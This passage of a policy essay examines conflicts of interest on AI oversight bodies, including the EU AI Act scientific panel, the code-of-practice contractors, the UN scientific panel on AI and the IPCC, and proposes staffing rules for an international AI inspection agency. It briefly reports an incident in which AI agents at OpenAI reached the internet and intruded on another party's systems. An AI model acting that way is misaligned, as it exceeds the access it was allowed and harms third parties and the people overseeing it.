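ICCL thought managing conflicts would not be enough. It argued that AI companies had spent years funding think tanks and academics to influence regulators indirectly. It quoted David Michaels, a former head of the American workplace safety agency, as saying that a conflict "cannot be managed. It must be eliminated." ICCL expected the Commission to have little trouble finding excellent researchers without such ties, since European governments fund so many. Experts with conflicts could join the AI Act's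 separate advisory forum, which includes industry.

An article in Tech Policy Press, *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, took the opposite view. It noted that the best people in the field often have research grants from companies or contracts to attack their models, but argued that this need not matter if enough of the panel's members have no such ties. It also criticized earlier European expert groups for including too many generalists who knew little about the most advanced systems.

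The final rules are closer to the second view, which seems reasonable for this panel because excluding everyone whose university had taken a company's money would have removed much of the field. But a mixed panel is only safe if the Commission assigns each case to members without ties to the company involved. If the three members who write an opinion have such ties, the independence of the other 57 does not help.

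### The panel's members

The Commission announced the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). According to the Commission's page on the panel, most members work in academia, and the others work in public bodies, independent research or civil society. The page links to a public document with all the members' biographies and declarations of interest.

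The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of the University of Cambridge, as chair. Several other members have ties to the UK taskforce. Bengio sat on its advisory board. Mantas Mazeika works for the Center for AI Safety (CAIS, 2026) and Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, and both organisations were partners of the taskforce. Miles Brundage worked at OpenAI until 2024, recently enough that he would have to declare the job. None of these ties breaks the rules or suggests misconduct.

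Staff of organisations that test models, such as Apollo, are a borderline case. Their employer may have contracts with AI developers, but the regulation bars only an expert's own contracts. The Commission has to judge from the expert's declaration whether the employer's business matters for a given task.

The House of Lords committee's worry about groupthink applies here too, but the panel's make-up provides some protection. The rules call for at least one member from each EU country where there is a suitable candidate, and no more than three from any one country, so the panel also includes many people from outside that circle. Its agenda already covers the most serious risks: in October 2026 it held a special meeting on incidents in which people lost control of models, and on self-improving AI systems.

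### The contractors for the code of practice

The main European dispute over outside advisers began before the panel existed. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models are broad, so the Commission ordered a code of practice to explain how companies could meet them. In September 2024 it appointed 13 experts to draft the code with comments from nearly 1,000 participants. It also hired the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies, a think tank, to support the work.

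Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, objected to the consultancies and prepared a complaint for 4 June 2025 to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. Kroet (2025) reported its main points in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*. In 2023 Wavestone said it would work with Microsoft to introduce Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, in French companies, and in 2024 Microsoft named it a partner of the year. Intellera belonged to Accenture, which earns substantial revenue from selling generative AI services. The Commission's tender had ruled out contractors with conflicting interests that might harm their work.

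These commercial ties create at least a perceived conflict of interest, but it is much less clear whether they weakened the code. A consultancy may prefer light rules for Microsoft if it installs Microsoft's products, or complicated rules if it sells compliance advice. The complaint, as Kroet reported it, was about the firms' interests and did not identify any passage they had altered. The Commission could have reduced the doubt by publishing how it had assessed the two bidders. Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reported that, according to the campaign groups, the Commission had not answered their follow-up questions.

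The groups had also made a broader accusation in April, when Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* argued that large technology companies had weakened the code. It quoted a confidential paper in which Meta called a draft "regulatory overreach". The groups said technology companies had better access to the drafting than other participants, which the Commission denied. On 30 June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) alleged in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had given a few leading American companies privileged access in the final stages. Lobbying by a company is not a conflict of interest, since everyone knows whom its lobbyists work for. Lobbying is harder to judge when the people helping the Commission weigh the lobbyists' comments also do business with the company.

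The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025 and later confirmed it as an adequate way to comply with the AI Act, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, does not appear to have published a finding on the contractors. In spring 2026 she listed three continuing inquiries related to AI, none about the contractors, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*. One concerned gaps between the code and the Act, including on energy use. She closed an inquiry into AI models' energy consumption in October, according to *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026).

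According to a decision by the European Ombudsman, the Commission had previously ended a contract with a consultancy specialising in competition law because people might perceive the result as biased. It had also improved its guidance to staff on assessing bidders' conflicts of interest.

### AI standards and the industrial AI envoy

Corporate Europe Observatory had more success with a complaint about technical standards. Two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing standards that companies can follow to show that their high-risk AI systems comply with the Act. The committee drafting them does not publish its members' names, whom they represent or the minutes of its meetings. The campaign group argued that large technology companies dominated the committee.

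The Commission replied that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produced, that data protection and copyright prevented wider release of the minutes, and that an exceptionally high number of civil society experts were taking part. When Anjinho opened an inquiry in September 2025 (*How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*), she found the Commission's denial of responsibility difficult to reconcile with court rulings that require it to monitor such work in detail. On 27 November 2026 she asked the Commission to improve transparency (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*). The EU publishes the interests of 60 people who advise on its AI law, but the public cannot see who is writing the standards that the courts treat as part of that law.

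She is also examining a case that resembles Clifford's. In 2026 the Commission appointed Jim Hagemann Snabe as its special envoy for industrial AI, a post outside the AI Office. He chairs the supervisory board of Siemens, which has a large stake in the AI market, and sits on the boards of the investment fund Temasek and Bloom Energy, which supplies power equipment to data centres. Corporate Europe Observatory alleged that he also owned AI shares worth millions of euros. In June, four campaign groups asked the Commission to revoke the appointment, though they acknowledged that he had suspended his advisory roles at Google Cloud and the software company C3.ai (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov 2026, *TI EU and civil society groups call on Commission*).

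The Commission had not replied when Anjinho opened her inquiry on 10 September, as Engelbrecht-Bogdanov (2026) wrote in *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment*. The Ombudsman's case page, *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations* (2026), describes the conflict as alleged. The Ombudsman appears to have made no finding by early December.

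### Japan, Canada, South Korea and Singapore

Four other governments set up AI safety institutes in 2024, mostly by building on public or academic bodies. Japan placed its institute in a government technology agency, under Akiko Murakami, a data executive at the insurer Sompo Japan who had earlier worked for IBM. South Korea put its institute in a state-funded research centre and chose a university professor, Kim Myung-joo, to lead it. Singapore made an existing centre at Nanyang Technological University its institute. Canada's institute belongs to a government department, and CIFAR, a research organisation, runs part of its research.

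None of the four is widely known for a staffing dispute like those over Hogarth and Christiano. This may be partly because none of them recruited its first head directly from a company that builds the most advanced models. But the lack of controversy is weak evidence that the rest of the staff have no conflicts of interest. Clifford's indirect holdings, for example, became public only through an information request. If an institute borrowed an engineer from an AI company and published neither the arrangement nor the engineer's interests, outsiders might not know there was anything to dispute.

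## What the disputes imply for an international AI agency

No international agency tests AI models yet. The closest equivalent is the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts who review existing research and report on it to governments. It ran into a conflict-of-interest dispute less than seven months after its first meeting. An agency with inspectors and access to unreleased models, which the panel lacks, would probably face harder disputes.

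### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the panel on 26 August 2025 by adopting the resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The resolution provides for an annual report on the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI, plus shorter "thematic briefs" when the panel thinks them necessary. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity. At most two can share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot join.

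The post is unpaid, according to the UN's *Open Call for Candidates*, so most members need another employer. That makes some conflicts of interest almost inevitable.

More than 2,600 people applied for the 40 places. In *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said three UN bodies had reviewed the candidates: the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital office. In February 2026, the General Assembly appointed the 40 people he had recommended. In March, the members elected Yoshua Bengio, who also sits on the EU's scientific panel, and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs.

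The UN's *Panel Members* lists employees of Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta, Salesforce and the Russian bank Sberbank. At least three other members hold senior posts at smaller firms they founded or run. The EU's panel, which bars anyone who works for an AI provider, would have had to reject most of these eight. However, their jobs are public knowledge, and a researcher at Google DeepMind may know things about advanced AI that few professors do.

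### What the resolution left open

The disclosure rule changed while governments were negotiating it. A draft published in June (UN, 2025) encouraged candidates to disclose "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts. The next draft (UN, 2025) required disclosure but dropped those three adjectives.

The final resolution kept both changes. Candidates must disclose "all conflicts of interest", including financial, professional and personal interests that may affect their impartiality, and must keep doing so once appointed. Without the word "perceived", a candidate who is sure that an old grant has no influence on them can more easily leave it out, even if a reasonable outsider would question its influence.

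The resolution contains no rule on who reads the declarations, when a member must step aside, or whether any of this is made public. Tony Oweke, in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, explains that governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague text, so the panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs have to write its rules of procedure. Oweke is not neutral, because he had negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries that wanted governments to have more say over the panel, but the resolution's text supports him on this point.

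The UN's scientific panel on AI has some safeguards. Its members have the status of UN "experts on mission" and have promised not to accept instructions from any government or other source, according to the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). That promise does not cover interests such as shareholdings, which can influence a member without any instructions. Guterres told the members at their first meeting that conflict-of-interest safeguards supported their independence (*Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*).

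Peter Kahl (2026) writes favourably of these safeguards in *One Expert, Many Seats*, saying that the selection process included an assessment of candidates' declarations before nomination, with recusal agreed where necessary. If so, the UN did more than the resolution required. But it does not appear to have published the declarations or any list of recusals. Without them, outsiders have to take the assessment on trust, much as British MPs had to in December 2023, when Sarah Munby told them that her department had checked Ian Hogarth's investments.

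### The dispute over the panel's funders

The panel's preliminary report, published in July 2026, acknowledges money and other help from the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and from the Omidyar Network Fund, a private foundation.

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, objected that naming donors did not manage their influence. The panel's report gave no amounts or conditions, did not separate cash from in-kind support, and did not include members' declarations of interests. The critics, who work at Umeå University in Sweden, said this was "not evidence of capture" and that they did not doubt the members' integrity.

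They also disclosed that one of them, Virginia Dignum, had sat on the UN body that proposed the panel. The site that published the article added that it had received a grant from the Omidyar Network. Both disclosures were brief and let readers judge for themselves, and the critics were asking the UN for little more than that.

After surveying the whole field, the panel devoted its first thematic brief, dated 21 September, to an incident at OpenAI. AI agents there had got onto the internet and intruded on another party's systems, in what became known as the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident.

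Four days later Nafeez Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, alleged that the "supposedly independent" panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, the AI companies it assessed. According to the headline, the UN had acknowledged "conflicts". This is weak evidence of misconduct, because an organisation that requires people to disclose conflicts expects to find some, and an official could use the same word for a grant that a member had declared and the UN had already dealt with. In its *FAQ* about the panel, the UN says that disclosure and service in a personal capacity help to keep the advice impartial, and that the UN does not review or approve the findings.

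A donor can be connected to such a panel in two ways, which need different remedies. One is by funding the panel itself, which pays for meetings and staff. No member gains personally, but the panel may hesitate to offend a donor whose support it needs next year. Recusal cannot help, because every member depends on the same budget. Tucker and colleagues suggest pooling contributions so that no donor's money pays for a particular report. The UN already has a partial barrier, since the staff who help draft reports answer to the panel on content and to the United Nations University only on administration.

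Money for a member's own institute affects only that member. For example, Bengio's institute, Mila, once had a grant from Open Philanthropy. The remedy is to declare the grant and, if the donor has a large stake in a company under review, to keep the member out of that review. Members' declarations would cover such grants and the panel's accounts would cover its budget, so publishing only one would leave the other undisclosed.

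The brief shows little sign of bias towards OpenAI. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the brief treats a failure of corporate oversight as a technical problem with the model, which shifts blame away from the company. They also list the panel's "structural opacity" among their concerns. But in a passage they quote, the panel traces the agents' behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment". Many researchers are also concerned about losing control of AI, regardless of who funds them.

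The members' jobs would not all have biased the brief in the same direction. A member employed by Google or Meta might have welcomed criticism of OpenAI, a competitor. The UN does not appear to have disclosed whether members from rival companies helped write the brief. A published list of recusals would show whether they did.

### How the climate panel handles conflicts

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) also began without a conflict-of-interest policy. The InterAcademy Council, a body set up by the world's science academies, reviewed the panel's procedures in 2010 after critics found errors in an IPCC report, including a false claim about how soon Himalayan glaciers could disappear. The council recommended a rigorous conflict-of-interest policy, and the IPCC's member governments adopted one the following year. The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of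 Interest*, which covers the academies' own studies, gives their reasoning that allegations of conflict or bias can undermine a report however competent its authors are.

The IPCC's policy applies to its elected leaders, authors, review editors and technical support staff. They must disclose current financial or professional interests that could significantly impair their objectivity or give someone an unfair advantage. A former job that can no longer affect the person's behaviour does not count.

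Under the policy, an opinion from which the person gains nothing is a bias, not a conflict of interest, and the policy deals with bias by choosing authors who disagree with one another. NIST could have used that distinction in 2024, when critics of Paul Christiano's appointment did not separate his beliefs about AI from his ties to organisations.

Oweke explains that the IPCC's plenary, in which every member state has a seat, decides the conflict-of-interest policy, and elected officers administer it. A standing committee reviews the individual declarations, which remain confidential. At the AI panel, by contrast, the leaders must write the rules that apply to them. Northern governments had insisted on keeping the panel at a distance from states because they feared political interference. They avoided that problem but left nobody outside the panel to judge its members' conflicts.

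Other bodies are more open than the IPCC. Tucker and colleagues point to the European Medicines Agency, which publishes experts' declarations in a searchable database, and to the World Health Organization, which discloses members' interests before meetings and reports.

The AI panel also has reason to be more open than the IPCC because it works much faster. An IPCC assessment takes six or seven years and goes through several rounds of outside review, where other scientists can catch one author's slant. The AI panel wrote its first report in three months, and its thematic briefs get less scrutiny than its annual reports. Readers therefore depend more on the members' impartiality.

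### Who would approve and publish an agreement

An international agency set up by governments to inspect advanced models might want to hire someone with investments like Hogarth's. In Britain, a permanent secretary negotiated the terms, and two parliamentary committees pressed her to reveal them. In the United States, a criminal statute applied, and a senior official could waive it in writing. An international agency would have no permanent secretary, no single parliament and probably no criminal law of its own.

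The agency's head could approve agreements quickly but would also be the person most eager to fill the post. The American waivers had the same weakness because they came from a lawyer working for the president who had chosen the official.

Member states could decide instead. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, recommended that a council of 40 states approve the panel's experts by a two-thirds majority. They cited the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose board has 35 member states, and the International Civil Aviation Organization, whose council has 36 and appoints an expert commission. This could work for choosing senior people, but it would be a bad way to examine their finances, because delegates would read about the savings, debts and family businesses of people from rival countries. Candidates would know that some delegates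 would use this information.

It would be better for states to write the rules and for a small ethics committee to apply them. The committee's members should have fixed terms and no part in recruitment, so that they lose nothing by rejecting a candidate. Tucker and colleagues proposed a standing committee with recusal rules for the UN panel.

The agency's founding rules would also need to set a deadline for publishing officials' terms. Hogarth's terms took 16 months to appear even though Baroness Stowell wrote letters about them, and no legislator would have clear authority to press an international agency to publish. The agency could publish a senior official's terms on the day the job starts, add company names once the sales are complete, and give only annual totals for ordinary inspectors.

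The committee should ask about other public roles as well as private interests, because the same few experts advise many governments. Kahl notes that, besides his roles on the UN and EU panels, Bengio has chaired the International AI Safety Report for the British government and heads the group that advises Canada's institute. In 2025 Britain gave notice that it would award Mila a £720,000 contract without competition, partly because of Bengio's work as the report's chair. The government prepared the conflicts assessment that the law requires but did not publish it. Kahl alleges no wrongdoing but argues that each institution may check its own decision properly while nobody considers how the roles affect one another.

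### Staff lent by governments

An international agency would probably borrow many of its staff from national institutes, since few other places employ people who test advanced models. An official on loan may own no shares in AI companies and still depend on their home ministry for salary, promotion and a job to return to.

National ties led to an objection at the UN before the panel had met. Ukraine abstained when the General Assembly appointed the members, and a UN account of the meeting records its representative's "serious concerns regarding a potential conflict of interest" over Russia's nominee, who he said was managing a leading state-owned bank. The only Russian on the panel, Andrei Neznamov, is managing director of human-centric AI at Sberbank, a much narrower job than running the bank. Like every other member, he has promised to take no instructions. He also chairs Russia's national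 AI ethics commission, but he is not the only member who advises his government. Yutaka Matsuo chairs a committee of experts on AI strategy for Japan, one of the panel's donors.

The United States also objected. The Inquirer reported that the Trump administration was concerned about "the nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the panel, and that it would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. Publishing the members' declarations would weaken the complaint about transparency, though it would not satisfy a government that opposes the very idea of the panel.

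Staff can end a tie to a company by selling shares or waiting a year, but neither step does much about loyalty to a country. Banning staff from inspecting companies from their own country would work badly, because American and Chinese companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. American staff would end up inspecting Chinese models and Chinese staff American ones, and each company would worry that its secrets were going to a rival power.

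Inspection teams of mixed nationality would be safer. An American model could be inspected by one American, who is more likely to know how the company works, and two people from other countries, with all three signing the result. The agency should pay borrowed staff from its own budget. It could also require a waiting period before they take a national job that deals with the companies they inspected. Governments might lend fewer people on those terms, but they would have less influence over the people they did lend.

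Company and national interests can also overlap. A government that owns part of a chip company, or wants its own developers to win, gains when an inspector finds faults abroad. The inspector would not declare this unless the form required them to name their employer at home and list what that employer owns.

### The cost of selling shares

Requiring recruits to sell their shares costs some of them far more than others, because private shares are harder to sell than listed ones. This would matter for people like the founders of small AI firms in Spain and South Africa who sit on the UN panel.

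Selling at a discount also does more harm to a person with less money. Suppose two recruits each hold shares worth $200,000 and can sell them only at 30% below that value. Each would lose $60,000, which is 3% of the first recruit's wealth if she has $2 million in total, but 30% of the second's if the shares are all he has. The wealthier recruit is more likely to come from a rich country, so a rule that treats them identically would tend to fill the agency with people from the countries that already dominate AI. The American test for waivers would make this worse, because it favors people whose holdings are a small share of their wealth.

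The price rule that the UK applied to Hogarth has a similar effect. A wealthy investor can give up any later gain and still live comfortably, but somebody from a poorer country may be giving up their only chance of becoming well off. They may also owe tax at home on a forced sale.

The agency could reduce these costs without letting people profit from their work. It could cover the tax and the discount, up to a limit, from a fund that all member states pay into. It could let a founder keep shares in a company that has nothing to do with advanced models, as the UK did with some of Hogarth's holdings. If a recruit can't sell yet, it could allow several months for the sale and assign other work in the meantime. It should not buy the shares itself, because it would then own part of a company it might inspect.

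### Strict exclusion, managed ties and a mixed model

Strict exclusion means appointing nobody who has a current tie to an AI company. The rule is simple and predictable, and nobody needs to decide how much influence a given shareholding has. An agency also loses little by it if the job is to review published research. With more than 2,600 applicants for 40 places, the UN could almost certainly have found good replacements for the members who work at companies.

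Morse and colleagues wanted such a rule for the panel's main committee. They would have excluded current employees of companies and governments, and consultants who earn significant sums from either, but not former employees. The restriction on government ties may be too strict for an international body, because in many poorer countries the state employs a large share of the AI researchers, and a few of them would be hard to replace.

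An agency that tests unreleased models would have a much smaller pool of qualified people to hire from, as the UK taskforce did in 2023. If a rule had also barred former AI company staff, the taskforce would have had to train most of its testers from scratch while the models kept improving.

Even if the agency excluded company staff, companies would still have plenty of influence over the evidence. Tucker and colleagues noted that the UN panel warns about developers assessing their own systems, yet bases many of its claims about AI's abilities on developers' test results. Someone who used to run those tests at a company might be the best person to find the tests' weaknesses.

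The UK and US mostly managed ties instead, through disclosure, sale of financial interests and recusal. This keeps the expertise and suits work that divides into separate cases, such as tests of different companies' models, but it suits a general report less well. The UN panel's report represents a "broad consensus" among members, so a member recused from one passage about an employer still helps decide how much of the report covers that employer's industry.

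Under a mixed model, people with industry ties give technical advice and others make the decisions. Morse and colleagues proposed working groups of 15 to 20 experts, of whom no more than three could have such ties. A committee with no industry ties would write the main report, and companies could comment through a separate council. States could add dissenting footnotes but would need a two-thirds majority to change the text. Companies would share their knowledge with the report's writers through known channels, but no company employee would vote on the conclusions.

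Advice can effectively determine a decision before it is formally made. The UK institute's Alignment Project, which funds safety research, illustrates the risk. Bengio joined its expert advisory board in July 2025. By February 2026 the project was funding 60 research projects, including one led by Bengio at LawZero, a non-profit he founded. The grant, worth up to £697,756 over 21 months, goes to LawZero rather than to Bengio personally. The government told the House of Lords that the board had no role in choosing grants.

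That separation removes the most serious concern. But the board's members also guide the programme's research direction, as Kahl notes, and that direction affects who can win its money. The government's answer did not cover what members had declared or whether anyone had stepped aside. It is also unclear whether the board helped design the first call for proposals, which the institute published the day it announced the board.

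For an inspection agency, the mixed model still seems the best of the three. People with recent company experience could design tests and explain odd results. The people who choose which tests to run, judge whether a model passed and write the public report should have no current financial tie to any developer. To limit the influence of early advice, the agency could publish its test designs and invite outsiders to look for flaws in them before using them.

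### An inspector with shares in a rival

An engineer leaves Company A, a private AI company, and joins the agency as an inspector. She still owns $300,000 in Company A shares because the company will not allow any sale for another eight months. The agency needs someone to test a new model from Company B, a direct competitor, and she is available.

She has no tie to Company B, so a hurried manager might miss the conflict. If she reports a serious flaw and Company B delays its launch, customers may go to Company A. A 5% rise in Company A's value would earn her $15,000. The money may not influence her, but Company B could still use her shares to discredit an accurate report.

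Her interest could also make her too lenient. Suppose she suspects that a trick defeats the safeguards of both models. If she reports it, the agency will test Company A's model next, and her shares may fall. This gives her an incentive to look hard for faults that only Company B's model has and to overlook faults that both models share. A supervisor who watched only for harshness would miss this leniency.

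She would also learn when Company B plans to launch and how good its model is. That could help her decide whether to sell in eight months or hold on, even if she told nobody.

Keeping her away from Company A's models would solve none of these problems, and a ban covering every competitor's models would solve them but leave her with little to inspect. The agency could instead apply the UK's price rule before the test begins. She would commit to selling at the first opportunity, and any proceeds above $300,000 would go to a charity she had not chosen.

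As in Hogarth's case, the rule would not protect her if the share price fell. If the shares sold for only $240,000, she would lose $60,000. The agency could remove this reason to favour Company A by having the member states' fund pay the difference. A trustee outside the agency should run that fund, or the agency's own budget would suffer whenever Company A did badly.

Even then, she has worked at Company A and may have friends there. A second inspector, with no link to either company and preferably from another country, should repeat the most important tests. Someone else should write the conclusions. The ethics committee would approve the arrangement, since the manager who needs the test finished is poorly suited to judge it. Company B should be told about the arrangement before the test, and the final report should describe it without naming her.

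This is a lot of trouble for one inspector. If the agency couldn't spare a second inspector, it would do better to keep the first off the test until she had sold her holdings, and accept the delay. If this happened often, the agency would have hired too few people.

### Access by consent

None of these staffing rules would help if Company B refused to hand over its model. Ruberry reported for Semafor on 9 September 2026 that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the UK institute. The brief report gave no reason, and there may have been an ordinary one. Ruberry wrote that people in Britain feared only Washington would get to review the most advanced models. On the same day, Anthropic promised "wide-ranging access" to an institute that had reviewed cybersecurity incidents at OpenAI.

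A company that can refuse one tester and invite another has influence over both. Either may soften its next report, the refused tester to be invited back and the invited one to keep its access.

An international agency might be in a weaker position than the British institute, which belongs to a government that can pass laws and sign contracts. The agency would deal with perhaps half a dozen important companies, and losing the cooperation of one would seriously limit its work. It could also lose several at once if their home government told them to stop cooperating.

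Companies might also use consent to influence staffing. States that accept nuclear inspections can object to individual inspectors, and AI companies would probably want the same right. Some objections would be fair, such as one to an inspector who owned a competitor's shares, but others would be attempts to remove inspectors who were good at finding faults. The ethics committee should therefore rule on objections, and the agency should publish how many each company makes.

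While testing remains voluntary, the agency could announce each time a company withheld a model and publish the company's explanation. Companies that refused access would then face public scrutiny, and readers could see which companies the agency had most reason to please.

Only a right of access would remove the problem, and the agency could not grant itself one. Its member states could pass laws requiring inspection before a model is sold in their markets, much as the EU can already demand information from providers and evaluate their models. The agency's findings would then have legal consequences, and its staff's conflicts of interest would matter even more. Companies could use those conflicts to challenge an unfavorable report in court, as the ICCL warned the European Commission.
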